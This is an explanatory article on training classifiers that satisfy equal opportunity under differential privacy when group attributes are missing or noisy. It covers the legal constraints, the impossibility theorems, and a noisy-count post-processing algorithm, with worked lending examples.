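# Equal-opportunity learning under differential privacy when group attributes are noisy or missing

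## The problem: equal treatment of groups whose membership must stay private

A classifier is a rule that puts each person into one of two classes, such as loan applicants to approve and those to refuse. Developers usually fit these rules to records of past cases, and the resulting rule can serve some groups worse than others. Researchers have developed many methods to prevent this, but nearly all of them require data on who belongs to which group. People often prefer not to disclose protected attributes such as race, religion or sex, and developers often cannot lawfully ask about them.

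Differential privacy mathematically limits how much one person's data can change the distribution of an algorithm's output. An algorithm that meets this limit can learn from the protected attribute in aggregate while hiding each individual's value. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) began the study of classifiers that are both fair and differentially private. The random noise that provides the privacy reduces accuracy, fairness, or both.

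### Why developers lack clean group data

Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020) point out in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* that US credit card companies, for example, have no right to ask applicants about race, yet have had to prove that their decisions do not discriminate. After Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card, married couples reported on Twitter that the spouses had very different credit limits despite shared finances and similar incomes. To check its model for such bias, Apple would have had to guess each applicant's gender from other data that correlate with it, and checks based on such proxies can understate discrimination.

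As of late 2026, EU and US rules restrict the collection of group attributes but leave openings for bias testing. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits, with exceptions, the processing of special categories of personal data. These include racial or ethnic origin but not sex as such, according to the list reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*. Article 10(5) of the original EU AI Act was meant to let providers of high-risk AI systems process such data to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a, in force since 27 July according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, from the privacy association IAPP. Article 4a extends the permission to firms that deploy high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. It still applies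 only where the processing is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. Firms must also use state-of-the-art privacy protection, give no other party access to the data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a lender may not ask about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with exceptions that include mortgage monitoring, small-business lending data and self-tests of compliance. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that a rule in effect since 21 July 2026 ended the bureau's use of disparate impact, the statistical analysis of unintended discrimination.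 This has weakened the pressure on lenders to run self-tests. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, describes a suit that two organisations filed against the change on 29 October, the second such challenge according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

Even lawfully collected data can be wrong or incomplete. In a self-test, the lender must tell applicants that they need not answer, and may fill in missing answers from visual observation or surname. The resulting file mixes true answers, false answers, blanks and guesses. Financial institutions also tend to keep the data they have from model developers. Hamman, Chen and Dutta (2023), in *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?*, describe the usual arrangement, in which a compliance team holds the whole data set and developers see only the fields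 it releases.

### Equal opportunity, and why ignoring the attribute does not secure it

Write $A$ for the protected attribute, $X$ for a person's other features, $Y$ for the true label (1 if the applicant would repay) and $\hat Y$ for the decision (1 for approval). The true positive rate of group $a$ is the share of its truly positive members who get a positive decision, and the false positive rate is the same share among its truly negative members:

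$$\mathrm{TPR}_a = \Pr[\hat Y = 1 \mid A = a, Y = 1], \qquad \mathrm{FPR}_a = \Pr[\hat Y = 1 \mid A = a, Y = 0].$$

Equal opportunity requires the true positive rate to be the same in every group. With two groups, the true positive rate gap $|\mathrm{TPR}_0 - \mathrm{TPR}_1|$ must be zero or, in the approximate version, at most a tolerance $\gamma$. Equalized odds also applies this condition to the false positive rates. Demographic parity instead requires equal approval rates across groups, regardless of true labels.

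A group-blind classifier takes only $X$ as input when it decides, while a group-aware classifier also takes $A$. Leaving $A$ out of training as well does not guarantee fairness, because other features can reveal it, as zip codes can reveal race. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2019) make this point in *A Distributed Fair Machine Learning Framework with Private Demographic Data Protection*, citing the redlining effect.

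Removing every proxy for the protected attribute would not be enough. Mozannar and colleagues note that a model whose features are independent of the attribute can still violate equalized odds, because equalized odds conditions on the true label. Suppose that half of each group has a high credit score, so that the score carries no information about group, and that half of each group would repay. The lender approves the high scorers. The score predicts repayment well in group 0, where 80% of those who would repay have a high score, against 20% of those who would not. It predicts less well in group 1, perhaps because its members have shorter credit histories, and the figures there are 60% and 40%. The lender approves half of each group without seeing the attribute or anything correlated with it, yet the true positive rate is 0.80 in group 0 and 0.60 in group 1.

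As a running example, suppose a lender has 1,000 qualified applicants, 800 in group 0 and 200 in group 1. It approves 640 in group 0 and 120 in group 1, so the true positive rates are 0.80 and 0.60, a gap of 0.20. To close the gap, the lender could approve 40 more qualified people in group 1, refuse 160 more in group 0, or combine the two approaches. For example, bringing both rates to 0.76 would keep the total number of qualified approvals at 760. One person accounts for 0.005 of the rate in group 1 but 0.00125 in group 0, so mistakes and noise distort the smaller group's rate more. Most error bounds in this field depend on the smallest cell, which is the smallest share of the data with any one combination of group and label. Jagielski and colleagues write this share as $\min_{a,y} \hat q_{ay}$.

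### What differential privacy promises

Let $M$ be a randomised algorithm, and let $D$ and $D'$ be any two data sets that differ in one person's record. $M$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $O$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta.$$

A smaller $\epsilon$ means stronger privacy and more noise. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, one person's record can make an outcome at most about 1.11 times as likely, and at $\epsilon = 1$, about 2.7 times. $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions to this limit, and many algorithms work with $\delta = 0$.

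Work on fair classifiers often uses a narrower guarantee, attribute-only privacy. Jagielski and colleagues separate everyone's protected attributes from their features and labels, which are treated as insensitive, and let $D$ and $D'$ differ only in one person's protected attributes. This guarantee does not hide a person's features, label or presence in the data, so the algorithm may use all of those exactly.

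Both forms guarantee that an observer of the model can infer hardly more about a person's race than if that person had declined to give it. Jagielski and colleagues are explicit that this does not prevent a company from working out someone's race. If zip code and race correlate perfectly in the population, a private computation may reveal the correlation, and the company can then infer race from the zip code.

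Methods differ in who adds the noise. In the central model a trusted party, perhaps a regulator, holds the true attributes and adds noise to what it computes from them. (A European firm that relied on Article 4a would seem unable to give this role to an outsider, given the bar on access by other parties.) In the local model each person randomises their own attribute before anyone else sees it, usually by randomised response, which means reporting the true group with a known probability and another group otherwise. If $Q(z \mid a)$ is the probability that a member of group $a$ reports $z$, the requirement is

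$$Q(z \mid a) \le e^{\epsilon}\, Q(z \mid a') \quad \text{for every report } z \text{ and all groups } a, a'.$$

Nobody has to trust a data holder with the attribute in this model. Mozannar and colleagues observe that any algorithm later run on the randomised attributes, usually written $Z$, is also differentially private. The drawback is that the model adds noise to every record instead of to a few totals.

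The standard tool in the central model is the Laplace mechanism. Suppose the holder wants to release $k$ numbers computed from the data, $f(D)$. Their sensitivity $\Delta f$ is the largest total absolute change in the $k$ numbers that altering one person's entry can cause. The mechanism adds independent Laplace noise with mean zero and scale $\Delta f/\epsilon$ to each number, which makes the release $\epsilon$-differentially private. Jagielski and colleagues restate the theorem that, with probability at least $1-\beta$, no number is off by more than $\ln(k/\beta)\,\Delta f/\epsilon$.

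In the running example, the holder might release four counts: the qualified applicants approved and refused in each group. Moving one person to the other group lowers one count by one and raises another by one, so $\Delta f = 2$. At $\epsilon = 1$, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 2.8 people, and with 95% probability all four counts are within nine of their true values. An error of one standard deviation is about 0.4 percentage points of group 0's 800 and 1.4 points of group 1's 200. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the noise is ten times larger, so a typical error of 28 people is 14 points in group 1, while the gap the lender is trying to measure is 20 points.

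Two general rules let designers build whole learning algorithms out of such noisy steps. The first, composition, says that the $\epsilon$ values of separate computations on the same data add up, so ten releases at $\epsilon = 0.1$ together have the same privacy guarantee as one release at $\epsilon = 1$. If one accepts a small $\delta$, sharper theorems show that the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of releases, which matters for algorithms that use the data hundreds of times. The second rule, post-processing, says that anything calculated from a private output without going back to the data keeps the same privacy guarantee, so a lender can use noisy counts in any optimiser. The papers also use "post-processing" for a separate idea, fairness post-processing, which means changing a finished classifier's decisions to make them fair.

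### Why encrypted computation is not enough

Earlier proposals relied on cryptography. In secure multiparty computation, several parties jointly compute a result from their combined data, revealing only that result to one another. According to Jagielski and colleagues, Veale and Binns in 2017 and Kilbertus and colleagues in 2018 proposed versions of this for fair learning. A company whose consumer data exclude race trains a model together with regulators or other parties who hold the race data, either unencrypted or in encrypted pieces. The company never sees anyone's race, but it does receive the trained model.

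Jagielski and colleagues object that the model itself can reveal the attribute, and give the support vector machine as an example. This classifier draws a boundary between two classes that depends only on certain training points, the support vectors, and the trained model is usually stored as those points. If race is one of the features, the model therefore contains the race of every person among the support vectors, however well cryptography protected the data during training. This happens even when race is unrelated to everything else in the data. Differential privacy would have prevented the inference in that case, because there is no population-level pattern from which to infer race. Jagielski and colleagues add that similar leaks can occur even if a lender leaves race out of the inputs, as one might argue it should. They describe the support vector machine as only an extreme case of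 a model fitting its training data, and other researchers have recovered training points from neural networks.

Cryptography protects the attribute during the computation, and differential privacy limits what the result gives away. A regulator can use both together.

### Leaks through fairness queries and fair models

A fairness check is also computed from protected attributes, so its result can reveal them. Hamman and colleagues studied what happens when developers who cannot see the attribute may ask the compliance team for the fairness gap of any model they submit. In the running example, a developer can learn one qualified applicant's group by submitting a model that approves only that applicant. The signed gap, $\mathrm{TPR}_0 - \mathrm{TPR}_1$, is $+1/800$ if the applicant belongs to group 0 and $-1/200$ if the applicant belongs to group 1. Such a model would look odd to the compliance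 team, so Hamman and colleagues give a less conspicuous version in which the developer submits two models with almost the same accuracy, an ordinary one and a copy with one person's decision reversed, and subtracts one gap from the other.

The developer can work out everyone's group by querying about as many suitably chosen models as there are people and solving a system of linear equations. Far fewer queries are enough when one group is much smaller than the other. Hamman and colleagues propose adding differentially private noise to the answers. They scale the noise to how sensitive the answer is on data similar to the real dataset, rather than in the worst case.

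Their attack casts doubt on schemes that leave the demographic data with a separate holder but add no noise. In the framework of Hu and colleagues, a company sends the predictions of many random models to a third party that holds the demographic data, and the third party returns the index of each model whose predictions barely covary with the attribute. The company then builds its classifier from those models. Each reply answers a fairness query, and the scheme doesn't limit how much a long series of replies can reveal, although Hu and colleagues hold that the process reveals no demographic data.

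Fair training may also expose who was in the training data. Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, measured this with membership inference attacks, which use a model's loss on a record to guess whether it was in the training data. Blind guessing is right half the time. On synthetic data with 2,500 records, the attack was right 61.8% of the time for the smallest subgroup when the model had no fairness constraint, and 69.2% of the time under a tight equalized odds constraint. The rates for the other three subgroups hardly changed. The smallest subgroup made up about 2% of the records, or about 25 people in each training set, and Chang and Shokri argue that a neural network can satisfy the constraint by memorising them. The fairness gap fits this explanation, since it was 0.001 on the training data and 0.275 on fresh data.

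Newer evidence narrows the finding. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) ran three attacks against five fairness methods on ten variants of six data sets, and found that the effect on the risk varies with the type of model, the size of the subgroup and the method. The danger is probably real for small groups and flexible models, and much less certain elsewhere. They also found that differential privacy reliably lowered the risk but reduced accuracy unevenly, to near chance for some underrepresented groups. Attribute-only privacy would not lower this risk, because it leaves a person's presence in the data unprotected.

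### Three yardsticks

Measuring how much accuracy a private fair classifier loses to privacy requires comparing it with two other classifiers. The unconstrained classifier is trained only for accuracy, without privacy noise. The non-private fair baseline meets the same fairness constraint as the private classifier but learns from the true attributes without privacy noise. The drop in accuracy from the unconstrained classifier to the baseline is the loss due to fairness, and the further drop from the baseline to the private fair classifier is the loss due to privacy. If the three were right about a hypothetical 85%, 83% and 80% of applicants, the loss would be two points from fairness and three from privacy. Comparing only the unconstrained and private fair classifiers would show a five-point loss without separating the two causes, so privacy can be blamed for a loss that is largely due to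 fairness.

These comparisons mean little unless the classifiers are equally fair when measured on the true attributes. Noise can cause a classifier to miss its fairness target, and a lender usually gives up less accuracy by leaving the gap at 0.10 than by reducing it to 0.02. The baseline also matters. Jagielski and colleagues compare the error of their simpler method with that of its own noiseless version, and the error of their more elaborate method with that of the best fair classifier available, which is a harder standard. A group-blind private classifier needs a group-blind baseline, since otherwise the accuracy loss attributed to privacy would include whatever the lender lost by leaving the attribute out of its decisions.

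## What differential privacy rules out for fair classifiers

A constant classifier, which gives everyone the same decision, satisfies equal opportunity exactly. If a lender approves every applicant, the true positive rate is 1 in both groups. The rule also reveals nothing about anyone, because the lender can choose it without looking at data. But its accuracy is poor. If 65% of applicants would repay, approving everyone is right 65% of the time. Researchers call the accuracy of the best constant classifier trivial accuracy, and any useful classifier has to beat it.

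In *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) claimed that no learning algorithm can satisfy pure differential privacy ($\delta = 0$), always satisfy equal opportunity exactly, and also beat the best constant classifier. More data would not help, since the claim holds even for an algorithm that sees the entire population distribution. In that setting, two distributions count as neighbours if their total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is at most some small $\sigma$.

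### The gap in the first proof

Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found that the proof by Cummings and colleagues is invalid. They started from a classifier $h$ that satisfies equal opportunity on a distribution $D$, and constructed a neighbouring distribution $D'$ on which they claimed $h$ violates it. Under pure differential privacy, the algorithm can still output $h$ on $D'$, so it would sometimes output an unfair classifier. But the proof gives true positive rates of $1/4 - \tau$ and $1/4 + \tau$ on $D'$, when both rates are actually 1, so $h$ is still fair. Agarwal attributes the error to a misuse of conditional probability. The two figures appear to be shares of the whole population, but the definition requires shares of each group's qualified members.

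Agarwal thought the claim was true but the construction could not be repaired. For exact equality, that seems too pessimistic. Let $h$ be a non-constant classifier with true positive rate $r$ in both groups. If $r < 1$, adding a small fraction of qualified applicants from one group, of a type that $h$ approves, raises that group's rate and leaves the other's unchanged. If $r = 1$, adding qualified applicants of a type that $h$ refuses lowers the group's rate instead. Either way, $h$ is not exactly fair on the resulting neighbouring distribution. Agarwal's proof is longer but also covers approximate fairness.

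### Agarwal's theorem

A purely differentially private learning algorithm can output only constant classifiers if, on every distribution, each classifier it can output is at least approximately fair.

The proof begins with a classifier $h$ that $M$ outputs with positive probability on some distribution $D$. If $M$ never output $h$ on a neighbour $D_1$, privacy would require

$$0 < \Pr[M(D) = h] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_1) = h] = 0,$$

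which is a contradiction. So $h$ is also possible on $D_1$, and by the same reasoning on the neighbours of $D_1$. A finite chain of neighbours connects any two distributions, however different they are, so $h$ is possible on all of them. Since $M$ outputs only fair classifiers, $h$ must be fair on every distribution.

Only a constant classifier can pass that test. If $h$ is not constant, it decides differently for some applicant type in group 0 and some type in group 1. (If it decides differently for two types in the same group, its decision for any type in the other group must differ from one of those two decisions.) Suppose $h$ refuses people with features $x_1$ in group 0 and approves people with features $x_2$ in group 1. Consider a population of only these two types, in which 40% are group 0 members who would repay, 10% are group 0 members who would default, 40% are group 1 members who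 would default, and 10% are group 1 members who would repay. The true and false positive rates are both 0 in group 0 and both 1 in group 1. The gap in each rate is therefore 1, the maximum, so $h$ fails at any tolerance below 1. The same argument applies if $h$ favours group 0.

The theorem also holds for finite training sets, where the chain replaces one record at a time, but it requires the classifiers to be deterministic. Consider a rule that approves high scorers with probability 0.55 and everyone else with probability 0.45. Each group's true positive rate lies between 0.45 and 0.55 on any population, so the gap between groups never exceeds 0.10, and a lender can adopt the rule without consulting any data. If half the applicants would repay and the score predicts repayment perfectly, the rule is right 55% of the time, against 50% for a constant classifier. Randomised decisions therefore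 allow some improvement over a constant classifier under approximate fairness, though not much.

### The price of certainty

Jagielski and colleagues had already published two private algorithms with fairness guarantees and useful accuracy. Agarwal reconciles them with the theorem by saying that they use $\delta > 0$. This explanation works for their training algorithm, because once $\delta$ is positive, an output with probability $\delta$ or less on one data set can have probability zero on a neighbouring one, and the proof's argument along a chain of neighbouring data sets fails. But the explanation doesn't apply to their other algorithm, which adjusts a finished classifier using noisy group statistics and has $\delta = 0$.

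The theorem doesn't apply to that algorithm because it covers only algorithms that are fair with certainty, and this one's fairness guarantee may fail with a small probability $\beta$. The proof shows only that an unfair output has some positive probability, which can be extremely small. Each link in the chain can shrink the probability of an output by a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$, so with 1,000 records and $\epsilon = 1$, the whole chain can shrink it by a factor of about $10^{434}$. A lender willing to accept a 5% chance of missing the fairness target has no reason to worry about a probability that small.

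The algorithm's guarantee is also approximate and requires every combination of group and label to contain enough people. Without the allowance for failure, neither concession would be enough to avoid Agarwal's theorem. The theorem already covers approximate fairness, and the four kinds of people in the unfair population could each make up a quarter of it, so that no combination is small.

### When only the attribute is private

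Agarwal's proof does not carry over unchanged to attribute-only privacy, because it relies on changing people's features and labels as well as their groups. When only the group attribute is private, each step in the proof's chain of datasets can change only people's groups.

Even this is quite restrictive. In the running example, the lender approves 760 of 1,000 qualified applicants and refuses 240. If a purely private algorithm can output this classifier, and the classifier is group-blind, then the algorithm can also output it when the same people have different group labels. One possible labelling puts the 760 approved applicants in group 0 and the 240 refused applicants in group 1, so the true positive rate is 1 for group 0 and 0 for group 1. Such an algorithm can therefore be fair with certainty under every labelling only if it approves all of the qualified applicants in its data or none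 of them.

The classifier need not be constant. If the features predict repayment perfectly, a lender can learn the correct rule without using the group attribute, and that rule approves every qualified applicant in both groups. An imperfect rule could approve everyone who would repay, along with some who would not, and still do better than a constant classifier. Real credit data rarely allow this at an acceptable default rate, so equal opportunity usually can't be guaranteed with certainty. Allowing some probability of failure helps here too. Turning the true labelling into the bad one takes 280 changes of group, which at $\epsilon = 1$ can reduce the probability of learning the same classifier by a factor of about $10^{122}$.

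### Trivial accuracy without any privacy

Equal opportunity alone can cause some of the accuracy loss that these theorems attribute to privacy. In *On the Impossibility of Non-trivial Accuracy in Presence of Fairness Constraints*, Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues prove that for any set of possible features with at least two values, there are populations on which no classifier satisfying exact equal opportunity is more accurate than the best constant classifier. This holds even for randomised classifiers that use the protected attribute and are built with exact knowledge of the distribution.

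One of their examples has a single binary feature. Scaled to 800 applicants, it looks like this:

| Group | Feature | Applicants | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 | 135 (45%) |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 75 (75%) |
| 1 | 0 | 200 | 150 (75%) |
| 1 | 1 | 200 | 160 (80%) |

Approving everyone is right for 520 applicants, or 65%. The most accurate rule refuses only the 300 people in the first row, most of whom would default, and gets 30 more decisions right. But it lowers group 0's true positive rate to 75 out of 210, or 0.36, while group 1's stays at 1. To restore equality, the lender must refuse about 199 of the 310 people in group 1 who would repay. Even if it starts with the row where refusals reduce accuracy least, it loses about 137 correct decisions in group 1. Refusing only some of the first row doesn't help, since each correct decision gained in group 0 means losing more than four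 in group 1, so the most accurate fair policy is to approve everyone.

This can happen only when people with the same features and group can have different outcomes, because if the inputs determine the label, the perfect classifier has a true positive rate of 1 in both groups. Pinzón and colleagues also show that the problem cannot occur if each group contains some people who are more likely than not to be qualified and some who are more likely than not to be unqualified. Group 1 in the example has nobody of the second kind. The condition is mild, but it is worth checking before attributing a useless classifier to privacy, since the non-private fair baseline may be just as useless.

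### Perfect fairness in selection

Khalili, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Fairness and Privacy in Selection Problems*, describe a setting in which privacy and exact equal opportunity can coexist. An employer has to choose a fixed number of people from a pool of applicants. An existing model gives each applicant $i$ a score $r_i$ between 0 and 1. To choose one person, the employer uses the exponential mechanism, a standard private method that picks better options with higher probability:

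$$\Pr[\text{choose } i] = \frac{e^{\epsilon r_i/2}}{\sum_j e^{\epsilon r_j/2}}.$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ everyone has the same chance of selection, and as $\epsilon$ grows the top scorer's chance approaches 1. The privacy guarantee covers the features of the people in the pool but not the data used to train the model. Equal opportunity here means that a qualified applicant has the same chance of selection in either group, averaged over the pools that might arise.

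Khalili and colleagues prove that some positive $\epsilon$ makes the selection perfectly fair if qualified members of one group have the higher average score but qualified members of the other group are more likely to win when the employer takes the top scorer. This can happen when the second group's scores are lower on average but much more spread out. As $\epsilon$ grows, the mechanism shifts from favouring the group with the higher average to favouring the group with more top scorers, so the gap between them is zero at some point in between. If higher scores also indicate better odds of being qualified, this selection is more accurate than a uniformly random one.

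The $\epsilon$ that gives perfect fairness depends on the applicants' scores, so the employer cannot set it to suit a privacy policy. In an experiment with US credit scores that compared Asian applicants with White and Hispanic applicants combined, perfect fairness for a single selection required $\epsilon = 10.35$. Accuracy fell only from 0.97 to 0.94, but privacy was very weak, because at that $\epsilon$ a change in one person's score can make an outcome up to $e^{\epsilon/2}$, or about 177, times as likely. No positive $\epsilon$ achieved perfect fairness for three or four selections from these groups, or in a comparison of White and Black applicants. On synthetic data with ten applicants, perfect fairness for one selection required an $\epsilon$ of only 2.76, which gives stronger privacy, but accuracy dropped from 0.96 to 0.50.

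Khalili and colleagues explain that the impossibility claim does not apply because they keep the model fixed and limit the number of approvals, whereas Cummings and colleagues choose a classifier privately from a set. Khalili and colleagues' selection also has to be fair on only one distribution, which the employer is assumed to know, and this probably matters at least as much. The theorems require a learning algorithm, which does not know its distribution in advance, to be fair on every distribution.

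### The guarantee that remains

Alongside their negative result, Cummings and colleagues proved that a private learner exists that is, with high probability, both approximately fair and close to the best accuracy available to it. They also give an efficient algorithm that maintains accuracy under the same kind of guarantee. Agarwal lists fairness with high probability as a relaxation for future work, but Cummings and colleagues had already studied it.

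Under differential privacy, fairness must be approximate even when the guarantee may occasionally fail. Suppose the lender in the running example approves 608 of 800 qualified applicants in group 0 and 152 of 200 in group 1, so both true positive rates are exactly 0.76. Moving one of these approved applicants from group 0 to group 1 changes the rates to 607/799 and 153/201, which differ by about 0.0015. The same move breaks exact equality for every deterministic group-blind classifier that was exactly fair before and approves some but not all of the qualified applicants. If an algorithm achieves exact fairness with probability $1-\beta$ on every data set, it can output these classifiers with probability at most $\beta$ after the move. Privacy then limits the probability before the move to $e^{\epsilon}\beta$, which is about 14% for $\epsilon = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$. A positive $\delta$ would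 add only $\delta$ to this limit.

The approximation is coarser for small groups because privacy hides changes of roughly $1/\epsilon$ group memberships, and each change affects a small group more. Sanyal et al., in *How Unfair Is Private Learning?*, prove a related limit for data with many rare subpopulations, where an accurate private algorithm cannot also achieve higher accuracy on the minority subpopulations. They find that giving up some overall accuracy can allow good fairness even under strict privacy.

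What a purely private algorithm can promise is therefore a true positive rate gap of at most $\gamma$ plus some slack, with probability at least $1-\beta$. For the algorithm with $\delta = 0$, Jagielski and colleagues prove

$$|\mathrm{TPR}_a - \mathrm{TPR}_0| \le \gamma + \frac{8L}{n\epsilon - 4L}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{4k}{\beta},$$

where $k$ is the number of groups and $n$ is the number of qualified people in the smaller of the two groups compared. The rates are those on the training data, and every combination of group and label must contain more than $4L/\epsilon$ people. With two groups and $\beta = 0.05$, that minimum is about 20 people at $\epsilon = 1$ and 203 at $\epsilon = 0.1$.

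The running example has 200 qualified people in group 1, so at $\epsilon = 0.1$ the lender gets no guarantee. At $\epsilon = 1$, assuming the unqualified cells are large enough, the slack is 0.23, which is more than the 0.20 gap the lender wanted to close. This is a worst-case bound, and the noise in the counts at $\epsilon = 1$ typically shifts group 1's rate by only a percentage point or two. With 2,000 qualified people in the smaller group, the guaranteed slack falls to 0.02.

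## Adjusting a finished classifier with noisy group statistics

The algorithm behind this bound, by Jagielski and colleagues, corrects a classifier that the lender has already trained. It builds on a 2016 method by Hardt, Price and Srebro that randomly overrides some of the classifier's decisions, with probabilities that depend on the applicant's group. As *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) notes, this method lets a lender impose equal opportunity without retraining the model. It also suits differential privacy, because setting the probabilities uses the protected attribute only through a few totals, and a total over many people needs little noise to hide any one person's contribution.

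### From noisy counts to new decisions

The lender first trains a base classifier on features and labels, without the protected attribute. The holder of the attributes then sorts the $m$ training records by the base classifier's decision $\hat y$, the group $a$ and the true label $y$, and computes the share of records $\hat q_{\hat y a y}$ in each combination. With two groups there are eight shares. Changing one person's group changes only two shares, by $1/m$ each, so the holder adds Laplace noise of scale $2/(m\epsilon)$ to each share, however many groups there are. Measured in people, the scale is $2/\epsilon$, the same as in the earlier release of four counts.

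All later steps use only the noisy shares $\tilde q_{\hat y a y}$ and the base classifier, so the result has attribute-only privacy at level $\epsilon$, with $\delta = 0$.

The last step is a linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints. Its unknowns are the probabilities $p_{\hat y a}$ of approving a member of group $a$ who received decision $\hat y$ from the base classifier. Setting $p_{1a} = 1$ and $p_{0a} = 0$ leaves every decision as it was. If $\tilde T_a$ is the base classifier's true positive rate in group $a$, computed from the noisy shares, the rate after the overrides is

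$$\tilde R_a = \tilde T_a\, p_{1a} + (1-\tilde T_a)\, p_{0a}.$$

For equal opportunity, the program is

$$\min_p \sum_{\hat y, a} (\tilde q_{\hat y a 0} - \tilde q_{\hat y a 1})\, p_{\hat y a} \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\tilde R_a - \tilde R_0| \le \gamma + \frac{4L}{m\epsilon\,\min(\tilde q_{a1}, \tilde q_{01})}, \quad 0 \le p_{\hat y a} \le 1.$$

Here $\tilde q_{a1}$ is the noisy share of qualified people from group $a$, and $L = \ln(4k/\beta)$ as before. The sum equals the share of wrong decisions up to a constant. The fraction on the right is an extra tolerance that keeps the noise from excluding the solution the lender would have found with exact counts.

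Jagielski and colleagues wrote the program for equalized odds, with a second constraint of the same form on false positive rates. Khurana, Ravichandran and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Guarantees for Fairness Aware Plug-In Algorithms*, deleted that constraint to get the equal-opportunity version. The proof of the guarantee still holds, and it now requires a minimum number of people only in the qualified cells.

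To see what the program does, suppose the lender in the running example also has 600 unqualified applicants, 400 in group 0 and 200 in group 1, and wrongly approves a fifth of each:

| Group | Base decision | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Approve | 640 | 80 |
| 0 | Refuse | 160 | 320 |
| 1 | Approve | 120 | 40 |
| 1 | Refuse | 80 | 160 |

With exact counts and $\gamma = 0$, the most accurate way to close the gap is to approve half of the 240 refused applicants in group 1, chosen at random. This adds 40 good approvals and 80 bad ones, which raises the group's true positive rate from 0.60 to 0.80 and lowers accuracy from 77.5% to 75%. Refusing a quarter of the approved applicants in group 0 would also close the gap, but it would reduce the number of correct decisions by 140 instead of 40.

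The lottery triples group 1's false positive rate, from 0.20 to 0.60. Equal opportunity permits this increase, but equalized odds rules it out because it also constrains false positive rates. The best available policy under equalized odds lowers group 0's true positive rate to 0.60, and accuracy falls to 67.5%. This lender's accuracy is therefore 7.5 points higher without the false positive constraint.

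The program can have more than one solution. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) gives an example where exactly half of all applicants are qualified. Adding the same constant to all four probabilities then changes neither the accuracy nor the gaps, as long as the probabilities stay between 0 and 1. Near such a tie, a little noise can change the solution to a very different policy that is almost as accurate and fair. Two private runs on the same data could then treat the same applicant quite differently.

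### The guarantee in Theorem 3.1

Theorem 3.1 of Jagielski and colleagues contains the limit on the gap given earlier, $\gamma + 8L/(n\epsilon - 4L)$, together with a limit on the loss of accuracy. With probability at least $1-\beta$, both limits hold, and the second is

$$\text{error of the private classifier} \le \text{error of the non-private one} + \frac{24kL}{m\epsilon}.$$

The table evaluates the theorem for two groups and $\beta = 0.05$, which make $L$ about 5.08. The smallest cell contains 5% of the records.

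| Records | $\epsilon$ | People in smallest cell | Excess error at most | Gap slack at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 500 | 0.024 | 0.085 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 100 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 500 | 0.24 | no limit (above 1) |

With 10,000 records at $\epsilon = 1$, the guarantee is useful. A lender whose fair classifier would be wrong 20% of the time without privacy noise will be wrong at most 22.4% of the time, and the gap will exceed its target by at most 8.5 points. With 2,000 records the guarantee has little value, since an extra 12 points of error could make the classifier no better than approving everyone.

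The size of the smallest cell affects the limit on the gap but not the limit on the error. Misjudging a small group's true positive rate can leave a wide gap but causes few wrong decisions overall, because the group has few members. The limit on the error is a sum of the possible noise in all the cells, so it grows with the number of groups.

Both limits hold on the training data. For new applicants, Jagielski and colleagues defer to standard results in learning theory. The error limit is relative to the non-private version, which may itself be less accurate than the best fair classifier.

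### The size of the noise in the running example

For the lender with 200 qualified applicants in group 1, the guaranteed slack at $\epsilon = 1$ was 0.23, but the noise typically moves the measured gap by only about one percentage point, from 0.20 to perhaps 0.19 or 0.21. The noise in each count has a standard deviation of 2.8 people, which gives the true positive rate a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point in group 1 and 0.3 points in group 0.

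The 23 points in the proof are a sum of worst-case errors. With 95% probability, all eight noisy counts are within $2L/\epsilon$, or about 10 people, of the truth. An error of 10 people shifts group 1's rate by 5 points. The proof assumes the same error for group 0, as if that group were equally small, which brings the total to 10 points. The extra tolerance in the linear program adds another 10. The noisy total for group 1 may also be off by up to 20 people, which brings the sum to about 23.

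The extra tolerance also matters in practice. At $\epsilon = 1$ it is about 0.10 for this lender, even when $\gamma = 0$. Closing the gap lowers accuracy, so the program uses all its tolerance and leaves a gap of about 0.10. It approves only a quarter of the refused applicants in group 1. Its accuracy is about 76.3%, higher than the non-private fair baseline's 75% only because the private classifier is less fair. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the extra tolerance is about 0.20, as wide as the original gap, so the program may change nothing, even though the lender could still measure the gap to within about two points.

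A lender could leave the extra tolerance out. This would not weaken privacy, because the program would still use only noisy shares. The program would still have a solution, since giving everyone the same chance of approval satisfies the constraint whatever the noise. The worst-case slack on the gap would fall by half, to about 0.11 in this example. But the lender would lose the proof of the accuracy limit, which relies on the tolerance. The actual loss of accuracy would probably be tiny here. At $\epsilon = 1$ the noise typically changes the number of correct decisions by one or two out of 1,600, while the theorem allows for 244 extra mistakes.

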